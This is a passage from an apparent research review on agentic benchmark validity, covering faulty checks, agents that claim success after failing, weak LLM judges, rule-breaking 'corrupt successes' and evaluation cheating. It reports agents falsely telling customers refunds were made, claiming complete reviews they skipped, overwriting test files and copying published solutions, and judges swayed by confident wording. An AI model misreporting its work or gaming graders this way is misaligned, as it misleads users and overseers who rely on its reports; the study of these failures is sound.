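Errors in the agent's favour are harder to notice, because people investigate failures more readily than successes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for errors both for and against the agent. They compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which tests a benchmark's design, and applied it to ten well-known benchmarks.

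The checklist separates two requirements. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes a trial if and only if the agent completed the task. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. The OSWorld battery task lacks task validity, and the check that rejected the list of books lacks outcome validity. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

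The best-known example is an agent that passes by doing nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. This empty-reply agent scores 38%, compared with 35% for the GPT-4o agent in the original τ-bench results.

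In this case the database comparison works as designed. A well-explained refusal and silence produce the same outcome, so no check of the outcome can tell them apart. The grader would have to read the transcript, for example to confirm that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer that it couldn't be changed. A developer can at least measure the problem by first running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score beside the others.

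Other weak checks let through work that is plainly wrong:

- KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips and tests them on random numbers. The tests never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so programs that would fail on other inputs passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the measured share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.
- CVE-Bench asks agents to attack vulnerable websites. One attack makes a database pause with the command SLEEP, and the check searched the database's log for that word. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, whether or not the database ever ran the command. This inflated scores by 32.5 points until the researchers fixed it.
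- SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, left its test files where the agent could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work.

A single benchmark can both pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. WebArena sometimes searches an answer for the expected words and ignores everything else, so an agent can include irrelevant or contradictory material and still pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these errors, together with cases in which an LLM judge accepted an empty reply, inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. The July audit found that WebArena's text matching also rejected correct answers. On OSWorld, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

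Newer benchmarks still have these faults. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks from specialists. A language model read each checking program's code and wrote solutions intended to expose a fault. A second model tried to refute each finding, and the researchers counted a fault only after running the solution through the real program. They confirmed that the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In one genetics task, an agent could add any number of wrong genes to its list without losing marks. The solutions were written to expose faults, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of ordinary trials get the wrong verdict.

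Programming benchmarks have the most evidence on false passes, because researchers can write better tests and rerun old solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair reported bugs in real software projects, and a repair passes if it satisfies a set of tests. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored the top 30 agents using verdicts from a project that had strengthened those tests. For the median agent, the stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that had passed.

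METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The repairs were by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. A benchmark score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a project could use 60% of the agent's repairs. The maintainers' standard is stricter than fixing the bug, and METR points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human programmer would.

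### Why more trials don't remove these errors

An agent's luck varies from trial to trial, so its effect on the average shrinks as evaluators run more trials. Errors in the check behave differently. Let p be the probability that the agent really completes a task, a the probability that the check rejects valid work, and b the probability that it accepts bad work. Then the probability that a trial passes is

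q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Repeating the trial gives a better estimate of q but no information about the difference between q and p. If an agent always solves a task by a valid method that the check rejects, then p is 1 and q is 0, and the check will record a failure in every trial, even if there are a hundred.

More trials can make the result more misleading, because they narrow the confidence interval around a wrong score. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, but in ten of them the check rejects all correct work. The expected score is 63%. With one trial per task, the 95% interval for the score on these tasks is about 63% plus or minus 8.5 points, which includes the true 70%. With 25 trials per task, the interval narrows to plus or minus 1.7 points and excludes the true figure.

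Measures of consistency have the same weakness. An impossible task contributes zero to both pass@k and pass^k, just like a task that is too hard for the agent. The empty airline agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every value of k, which counts as perfect consistency.

Some errors vary between trials. A CAPTCHA may appear one day and not the next, and an agent may use the expected method in one trial and a different one in another. But a CAPTCHA can only turn a success into a failure, so averaging over many days still leaves the score too low. False passes and false failures within a benchmark would cancel out only if they were equally frequent.

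The corrected airline tasks show that we can't assume the errors affect every agent equally and leave the ranking intact. SWE-bench Verified provides a larger test of that assumption. Among its top 30 agents, the share of passing repairs that stronger tests rejected ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. Dong, Zhan and Hu estimate that the real spread in this share, beyond sampling noise, is about two percentage points. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.4 points. The differences in test error are therefore larger than the gaps that determine the ranking.

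Applying the stronger tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The stronger tests were more useful for separating broader groups. Under the original tests, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, while under the stronger tests only five remained in the leading group. Dong, Zhan and Hu treat the stronger tests as correct. They could only simulate the effect of wrongly rejected repairs, because no data on these exist for individual agents.

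Repeated trials can still help evaluators find faulty tasks. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is most likely broken, and it advises reading the transcripts. Zhu and colleagues add that an agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones may have found a shortcut. False passes are harder to detect this way, because a task that every agent passes may simply be easy.

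Anthropic, like Zhu and colleagues, also recommends writing a reference solution for each task and running it through the check. A pass proves that the task is possible and that the check accepts at least one correct answer. This would not have prevented the wrong verdicts on the list of books and the empty airline agent. To catch such errors, developers need to try the check on other valid solutions, which should pass, and on wrong ones, which should fail, as Dong and colleagues suggest.

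## Agents that report success when the task has failed

Benchmarks record the correct final state of a task, but a company whose agents serve real customers rarely has a comparable record. It has to rely on the agent's report or on a review of the transcript, often by an LLM judge, and either method can miss a false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how common false successes are and how well LLM judges detect them. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

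### Labelling the failures

Advani took 9,876 trials from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, covering eight models that the paper treats as separate families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's own check had passed 8,146 of the trials and failed 1,730.

The failures were then sorted by checking the agent's last message against two sets of text patterns. The first set matched claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The second matched admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failure counted as a false success if the message matched only the first set, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. If the message matched both sets or neither, the trial was ambiguous.

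| Business | Trials | Failed | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of the failed trials. Across the three businesses there were 616 false successes.

Advani checked the pattern-based labels against human readings of 200 failed trials, half from each of the two clear groups, and found that they agreed in 91.5% of cases. GPT-5, given the same trials and definitions, agreed with the human labels in only 83.5%. The check left out the ambiguous fifth of the failures, where patterns are most likely to go wrong. Dubois and colleagues ran into this problem in their own log analysis, where some transcripts contained clear refusals without any obvious keyword.

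The label is also broader than the refund example suggests, because the patterns don't distinguish an invented action from a truthful report of a mistaken one. If an agent exchanges the wrong item and then writes that the exchange "has been processed", the trial counts as a false success, even though the exchange took place. The customer is misled in both cases about whether the problem is solved, but a search for claims that no tool call supports would find only the invented action.

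In AppWorld, the second benchmark, agents carry out tasks in imitation personal apps, such as email, payments and music, and programs test the final state. Text patterns aren't needed, because an agent that finishes writes "success" or "fail" into a database field. Advani used only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail", and left out trials in which the agent stopped without writing anything. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed trials (75.8%), the agent had written "success". The trials used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

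### How many claims of success are false

When an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the chance that the message is false is not the same as the share of failures. If every successful trial ends in a claim of success, the τ²-bench trials contain 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so about 7% of the claims are false. The same calculation gives about 11% for the airline trials, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom.

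Some correct airline trials end in a refusal, so this estimate counts too many true claims and the real share is somewhat higher. Some of the 361 ambiguous failures may also contain false claims. If all of them did, the share would be 11%.

On AppWorld, the two agent designs wrote "success" in 2,014 trials, and 71% of those claims were false. To see why this is ten times the τ²-bench figure, let F be the share of trials that fail and s the share of failures in which the agent claims success. Then

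share of claims that are false = Fs / (Fs + 1 − F)

On τ²-bench, agents fail in 17.5% of runs (F) and claim success in 36% of those failures (s). If s had been 75.8%, as on AppWorld, the share of success claims that are false would have risen only from 7% to 14%. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks therefore comes from agents failing far more often on AppWorld. A claim of success from an agent that usually fails is weak evidence, even if that agent is no more likely than a better one to claim success after failing.

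GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its τ²-bench failures, the two Claude models in 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to argue that the request should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The benchmark's check sometimes rejects correct work, which pushes the estimate the other way because the agent then appears to have made a false claim. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it on the airline and retail tasks, for a total of 2,160 trials. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of these without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. Weighted to represent all the trials, their labels imply that the benchmark wrongly failed 11% of them. It failed 47% in total, so nearly a quarter of its failures were mistaken. If the same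 share of Advani's false successes were mistaken, about 5% of claims would be false instead of 7%. This correction is only approximate, because the two studies used different models and the labelled sample was small.

Newer models still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. A program then checked the tool records to see which files' contents had reached the agent. In 68% of 1,140 trials, the agent had seen no distinctive line from at least one file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers used large file sets with scattered evidence because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour,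 so the rates don't carry over to ordinary work.

Each set of files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had at least looked into every file.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That figure includes reports with only one wrong detail, so the rate of false success must be lower. But among 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted to when challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and told a developer that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for an older version, and the new version had not started.

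### Why telecom is different

Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes. Advani suggests that this is because the simulated customer has access to the phone and will tell the agent whether it has a connection. The agent therefore gets an independent report of the outcome before it writes its last message. An airline customer can't look into the reservation system, so nobody contradicts an agent that falsely says it has changed a flight.

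That is a plausible explanation, but the data include only one business of this kind, and it differs from the others in other ways too. For instance, the text patterns suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs. A false claim such as "your data should work now" would count as ambiguous because it contains none of the listed phrases. This can't account for the whole difference, though, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the telecom share would be 21%, less than half the airline's.

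Handovers may matter more, because an agent that passes an unsolved case to a member of staff counts as an honest failure. Telecom's 79% could therefore partly reflect how readily its agents hand over. Researchers could test directly whether customer checks reduce false successes by letting the simulated customer look up the reservation in otherwise unchanged airline tasks. If false successes then became rare, a company could expect some benefit from having a separate program read the record back before the agent replies.

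### LLM judges on the same transcripts

Advani gave five LLM judges about 95 false successes, 105 true successes and a similar number of honest failures from τ²-bench. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and rated its confidence in that verdict from 0 to 1. Advani combined the two answers into one suspicion score. A verdict of "completed" with confidence 0.9 gives a suspicion of 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence gives 0.9.

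The performance measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the judge tends to be more suspicious of true successes than of false ones. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are in the sample or on where the evaluator sets the threshold for flagging a trial.

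The judges worked under five prompts. In three, they read either the whole transcript, the transcript without the agent's last message, or only the customer's requests and the tool calls with their results. In the other two, they read the whole transcript with instructions to go through a checklist or review it turn by turn. Three of the judges also did the test with the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions.

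| Judge | Whole transcript | Last message removed | Tools and requests only | Checklist | Turn by turn | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 | – |
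| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 | – |

No combination exceeded 0.65, and most were close to chance. Advani argues that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, since Sonnet scored 0.640 without the specification and 0.632 with it. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the specification was given with the whole transcript, and Sonnet had scored 0.576 on the whole transcript alone. Adding the specification to the transcript helped Sonnet and GPT-4o a little and Llama not at all. Still, a judge with a list of the expected actions only has to compare it with the tool calls, and these three could not do that reliably.

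Advani attributes this to judges taking confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges gave honest failures much higher suspicion scores than failed trials with confident closings, by 0.27 to 0.36 on average. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success and the tool calls stayed the same. In the 45 cases where the original message contained an explicit admission of failure, GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict 11 times.

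The wording alone therefore changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Most judges improved only slightly when they couldn't see the last message, so the wording explains only part of the problem. Without the specification, a judge also has to work out which fare or item the customer should have received, which is a large part of the task.

In the AppWorld test, three judges saw lists of the agent's calls to the apps from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The best AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 0.54. This low score doesn't show that the judges were bad at recognizing failure, because all 200 trials had failed. A perfect judge of completion would have rated every trial equally suspicious and scored 0.5. Advani believes that the judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success, but reports no experiment that changed only the length.

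### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers to detect false successes. They count the words and pairs of words in a text, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false successes. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in the training data. A classifier takes about a millisecond per trial, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

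If a company has people review 10% of all conversations, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms would be false. The best judge found 13%. These two results are hard to compare because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and about 45% of the judge's. On the judge's sample, even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of the trials would have found less than a quarter of the false successes. After adjusting for this, the classifier is still several times ahead.

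Some of the advantage comes from how the test was built. The false successes were in the sample because their last messages contained phrases such as "has been", and the classifier used those same messages as input. Successful trials weren't filtered this way. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most informative words and phrases, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. But the training and test data in that check included the same tasks, so the classifier could have learned which tasks usually fail.

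A larger limitation is that the classifier needs labelled examples from the setting where it will be used. After training on either the airline or the retail business, it scored about 0.67 to 0.69 on the other, close to Sonnet's best score. The judges had no training examples. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, the simplest version of the classifier rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company would therefore first have to find a hundred or so of its own false successes another way, such as by checking its database.

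On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of calls scored 0.95. It learned, for example, that agents which mostly looked things up and changed nothing were likely to claim success falsely. But it too only separated false successes from honest failures, which the agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already does perfectly. The experiment did not test whether the classifier could tell true "success" entries from false ones, which is the useful distinction.

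### What newer judges can and cannot do

Advani's strongest judge came out in 2025. Later studies suggest that better models improve judging, though accuracy also depends heavily on what information the judge is given.

On the same airline and retail tasks, Im found that a small judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, passed 92% of the trials that the benchmark had failed. When it judged the same trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so averaging several verdicts would not have helped. Its verdicts matched human labels of whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 58% of trials, compared with 82% for the benchmark's check.

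Im also tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger 2026 model, on the 120 trials with human labels. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database in violation of the policy. Without the policy document, Sol passed six of those 11. With it, Sol caught all 11 but also rejected most of the trials that people had accepted, so the document made it stricter but no better at telling good trials from bad ones.

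Judges do considerably better on phone tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 trials in which agents had operated Android apps, then tested six judging methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best result came from giving Gemini 3 Flash a plain prompt with up to 48 screenshots, and more elaborate methods did no better. Pairs of students agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judge did about as well as a person.

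These trials are probably easier to judge than Advani's, since nobody selected the failures for their convincing last messages. Even so, the best judge marked about 15% of the failed trials as successes.

Wang and colleagues looked at cases where at least four of five methods were wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, most of these errors were successes marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures marked as successes. The choice of judge can therefore systematically lower or raise an agent's score.

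In seven of GPT-5-mini's errors, the agent had finished the task but the change wasn't visible on the screen. One agent added songs to a playing queue from a menu and never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the songs in it. In the opposite error, an agent typed a note with the right name and text but didn't save it. The note was visible in the editor, so the judges passed the trial even though the file didn't exist.

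A program that reads the phone's storage would catch the unsaved note. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that read the application's state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while an LLM judge matched them on 95. A judge can also be allowed to inspect the environment. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge working from the recording was right in 78% of AndroidWorld trials, and a system that could inspect the running environment was right in 90.5%. The system with access to the environment gave no verdict in 18% of the trials, and the researchers counted these as verdicts of failure.

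### Asking a narrower question

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people who analyse transcripts should define in advance what they are looking for, instead of asking open questions such as why an agent failed. A reader can tell from the transcript whether an agent repeated the same action ten times, but whether it completed the task depends on everything it did and on the state it left behind.

The best test of this idea comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave coding agents' reports, along with the transcripts that preceded them, to GPT-6 Astra. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, the model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When told to check each claim against the records and given a list of the kinds of error that such reports contain, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. One agent had described a list as having "infinite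 scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button, and the model noticed this only with the more specific instructions. The second method also required a verdict on every claim, so the list of errors may not explain all of the improvement.

Defined questions work well in some other studies too. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of healthcare office tasks, GPT-5.4 judged single steps and agreed with 112 of 120 human reviews. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed closely with people on narrow questions, such as whether a coding agent had used up its computer's resources. The judges struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

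A clear definition of a fault isn't always enough to detect it reliably. On web tasks, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports F1 scores of 84–90% for detecting needless repetition by an agent, but only 27–34% for detecting unintended side effects, which could be anywhere in the record or outside it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that its verifiers agreed with people less about the agent's process than about its outcome. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge missed most invented promises, even though they were also a defined fault.

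The transcript must also contain enough evidence to check the agent's claims. Yang and colleagues left out claims that the agent's records could not settle, so their 87% figure applies only to claims that a careful reader could have checked.

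## Correct outcomes reached by breaking rules or skipping the work

An agent can leave the database in the correct state even after breaking a rule or misleading the customer. In one τ-bench airline trial, a customer wanted to upgrade a basic economy ticket. Mistral-Large-3, acting as the agent, quoted an extra cost of $69 without looking up the fare. The customer agreed to pay $69 from a gift card, but when the agent made the change, the system charged $209. The agent mentioned the higher figure only afterwards. The final database matched the correct one, so the trial scored 1.

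This is a corrupt success. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), of the travel-technology company Amadeus, measure how common such trials are. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

### Comparing what the agent read, said and did

An agent in these tasks can read records, change them or write to the customer, and its instructions include the company's policy. Cao and colleagues compare the reads, changes, messages and policy with each other in four ways.

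| Check | What it compares | A violation in a trial that scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Tool results and the agent's statements | Kimi said a flight left at 5 pm, but the record showed 11 pm |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent said about it | Mistral told a Gold member that one bag was free, but the policy allows three or four |
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | Kimi sent a refund to a gift card without asking, after the customer had chosen a certificate |
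| Execution consistency | The agent's statements and its tool calls | GPT-5 offered a transfer, the customer accepted, and GPT-5 never made the call |

Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation. The gated score multiplies all six by the benchmark's own score, U:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

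The first four factors after U are policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency and data faithfulness. A single violation anywhere in the conversation therefore turns a success into a failure.

An LLM judge, GPT-5, decides each check after reading the policy, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript. It needs the transcript because some violations don't show up in the database. In one trial, a customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5, as the agent, looked up the profile, which showed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a member of staff with a note describing the customer as Gold. The trial passed because the benchmark only required the agent to look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. A real employee who trusted the note might have paid compensation that the customer wasn't entitled to.

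### What the gate does to the scores

| Agent and business | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
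| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the business. In retail, Mistral was seven points ahead of Kimi on the ordinary score but 11 points behind on the gated one. A company choosing between them would therefore pick a different model depending on which score it used, although neither model could reliably complete the same task cleanly four times in a row.

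GPT-5's retail pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%, but its pass@4 fell only from 92% to 87%. For nearly every task it ever solved, GPT-5 succeeded at least once without a violation, but it didn't do so every time. If each success had independently had a 27% chance of being corrupt, the gated pass^4 would have been about 17%. The actual figure is higher, so the violations were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks.

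The types of violation also differed between models. In the airline trials, false statements about policy or data made up 65% of the violations found in Kimi's corrupt successes and 55% of those in Mistral's. The figure for GPT-5 was 35%, and its most common violation was taking an action that the policy did not allow.

The size of the drop depends partly on the number of checks. An agent that passed each of six independent checks 95% of the time would have at least one violation in 26% of its trials, which is close to GPT-5's rate. Adding a seventh check could raise the corrupt share but not lower it. The figures are best read as these models' failure rates on this particular set of checks.

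### How reliable the judge was

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge marked as corrupt. They confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral, which is 94% to 95% for each model. They also confirmed 89% of a separate random sample of 150 of the judge's findings. False alarms at this rate would lower the corrupt shares by only a few percentage points.

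This is much better than the near-chance results Advani got from LLM judges, but the two tests measured different things. Cao's judge had the correct answer to the task and a list of specific faults to look for. More importantly, the researchers reread only the successes that the judge had flagged. They don't report how many corrupt successes it missed, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the three agents. If it judges its own transcripts more leniently, some of its lead over the other two agents comes from that bias, which the study doesn't test for.

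The human reviewers made errors too. In the published case notes for one task, they accepted GPT-5's statement that insurance can't be added after booking but treated nearly the same statement by Mistral as an invented rule. In the $69 case, the payment record showed $161, so they concluded that Mistral had invented an original fare of $131. But the system charged $209 for a new fare of $340, which implies an original fare of $131, so Mistral was probably right. Neither mistake changes the verdict, since both trials contained clearer violations. A few of the confirmed cases also stem from faults in τ-bench, such as a simulated customer who approved a booking and ended the conversation in the same message.

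### What counts as a violation

The gate gives every violation equal weight, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Kimi failed a check for saying that basic economy tickets can't be modified without mentioning that the cabin can be upgraded. That omission counts as much as charging a customer's gift card three times the agreed amount. An agent with many trivial lapses can therefore rank below one that occasionally does serious harm. The researchers suggest weighting violations by risk, but an airline and a bank might choose different weights.

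The share of successful trials that involve rule-breaking depends heavily on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench trials in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received full marks and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them, or 83%. But across all of the model's trials, passed or failed, 449 of 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, and a company's software might depend on the rule, but breaking it usually makes no difference to the customer.

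At the other extreme, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found few violations when it checked τ² airline trials against policy clauses that a program could test. Only 1 of 152 successes in one set of trials and 10 of 189 in another broke a clause. One reason is that a forbidden change to the database usually makes the final state wrong, so the trial fails the outcome check and isn't counted as a success. The rate isn't always this low on airline tasks, though. The paper also reports that 17 of 98 successes by another model, gemma-4-26B, broke at least one clause.

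The same paper found violations in 71 of 570 successful trials on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether malicious text in an agent's tools can redirect it. In 26 of the 71, the user had requested the same change that the policy forbade. The agent could not have satisfied both the task and the policy, so these violations reflect a conflict in the test more than carelessness by the agent.

*AutoOntologyBench* (2026) uses a much narrower gate than Cao and colleagues do. It cancels a success only if the agent made a forbidden change that took effect. It logs forbidden requests that the system blocked, but they don't affect the score. This avoids most arguments about trivial violations, but it would miss the false Gold membership, the wrong departure time and every other case in which the harm came from what the agent said.

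### Finding the answer instead of producing it

Coding and research agents can reach a correct result without doing the work the task was meant to test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its own past evaluations for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. It describes two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets access to information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the code it is supposed to repair. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without achieving the task's purpose.

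Cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of CAISI's transcripts on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and in at least 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the two kinds of cheating accounted for at least 0.1% and 0.2% of transcripts. These are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

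NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, not the model's. If a model searches the web when no rule forbids it, its score may still not measure what the evaluator wanted. NIST adds that such loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions. It also cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

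A score is evidence of an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement *protocol validity*. Its audit counts a trial as misleading when the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. A trial isn't counted if the agent opens a file containing the answer but doesn't use it. If the scoring is broken, so that an empty submission gets full marks, the trial counts even though the agent did nothing clever.

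They applied this to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, 331 of 494 passing trials (67%) were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper the problem came from and copied its solution. The rate was similar for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6. On AutoLab, another research benchmark, 24 of 36 trials were misleading. No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and several had no cases. For five benchmarks, the researchers looked only at transcripts that already seemed suspicious, so those rates are weak evidence about ordinary trials.

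An LLM judge made these decisions too. On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labelled, it found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine solutions, so the 67% is more likely to be too low than too high. That figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's much lower rates, because CAISI counted successes obtained by cheating as a share of all transcripts, while the Frontier Science figure covers only trials that passed. The benchmarks also differ in how easily an agent can find the answers.

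Copying went with higher scores in Frontier Science, where trials that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because agents might find papers more easily for some problems than for others, or the higher-scoring trials might differ in other ways.

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) ran a controlled experiment on *success provenance*, meaning whether a correct answer came from the information the test allowed or from an answer the agent picked up during the trial. Each model attempted the same questions in three conditions: with only the permitted material, with an extra source that stated the correct answer, and with an otherwise matching source that stated a wrong one. One question asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. The model got it wrong with only the permitted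 material, correctly answered "Alain Robbe-Grillet" with the correct source, and repeated the wrong name with the wrong source.

| Model | Permitted material only | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The success rate was 19 to 26 points higher with the correct source than with the wrong one. The sources differed only in the answer they gave, so the models must have been using that answer, and the difference can't come from having more to read. Part of the gap comes from wrong answers misleading the models. The correct source raised the success rate by only 11 to 18 points over the permitted material alone.

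The leaked answer also hid a difference in ability between models. The larger Qwen model was five points ahead of the smaller one on the permitted material, but the two were level once the correct answer was available. A leak can raise the score more for a model that fails more questions. The experiment used small, old models and short factual questions, and the researchers planted the answers, so it doesn't show how often leaks happen in practice.

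Repeating the trials would not reveal that an agent found a published solution instead of working one out, because an agent that can find the solution once can usually find it again. Repeating them would not reveal a faulty check either.

### Quality that tests do not measure

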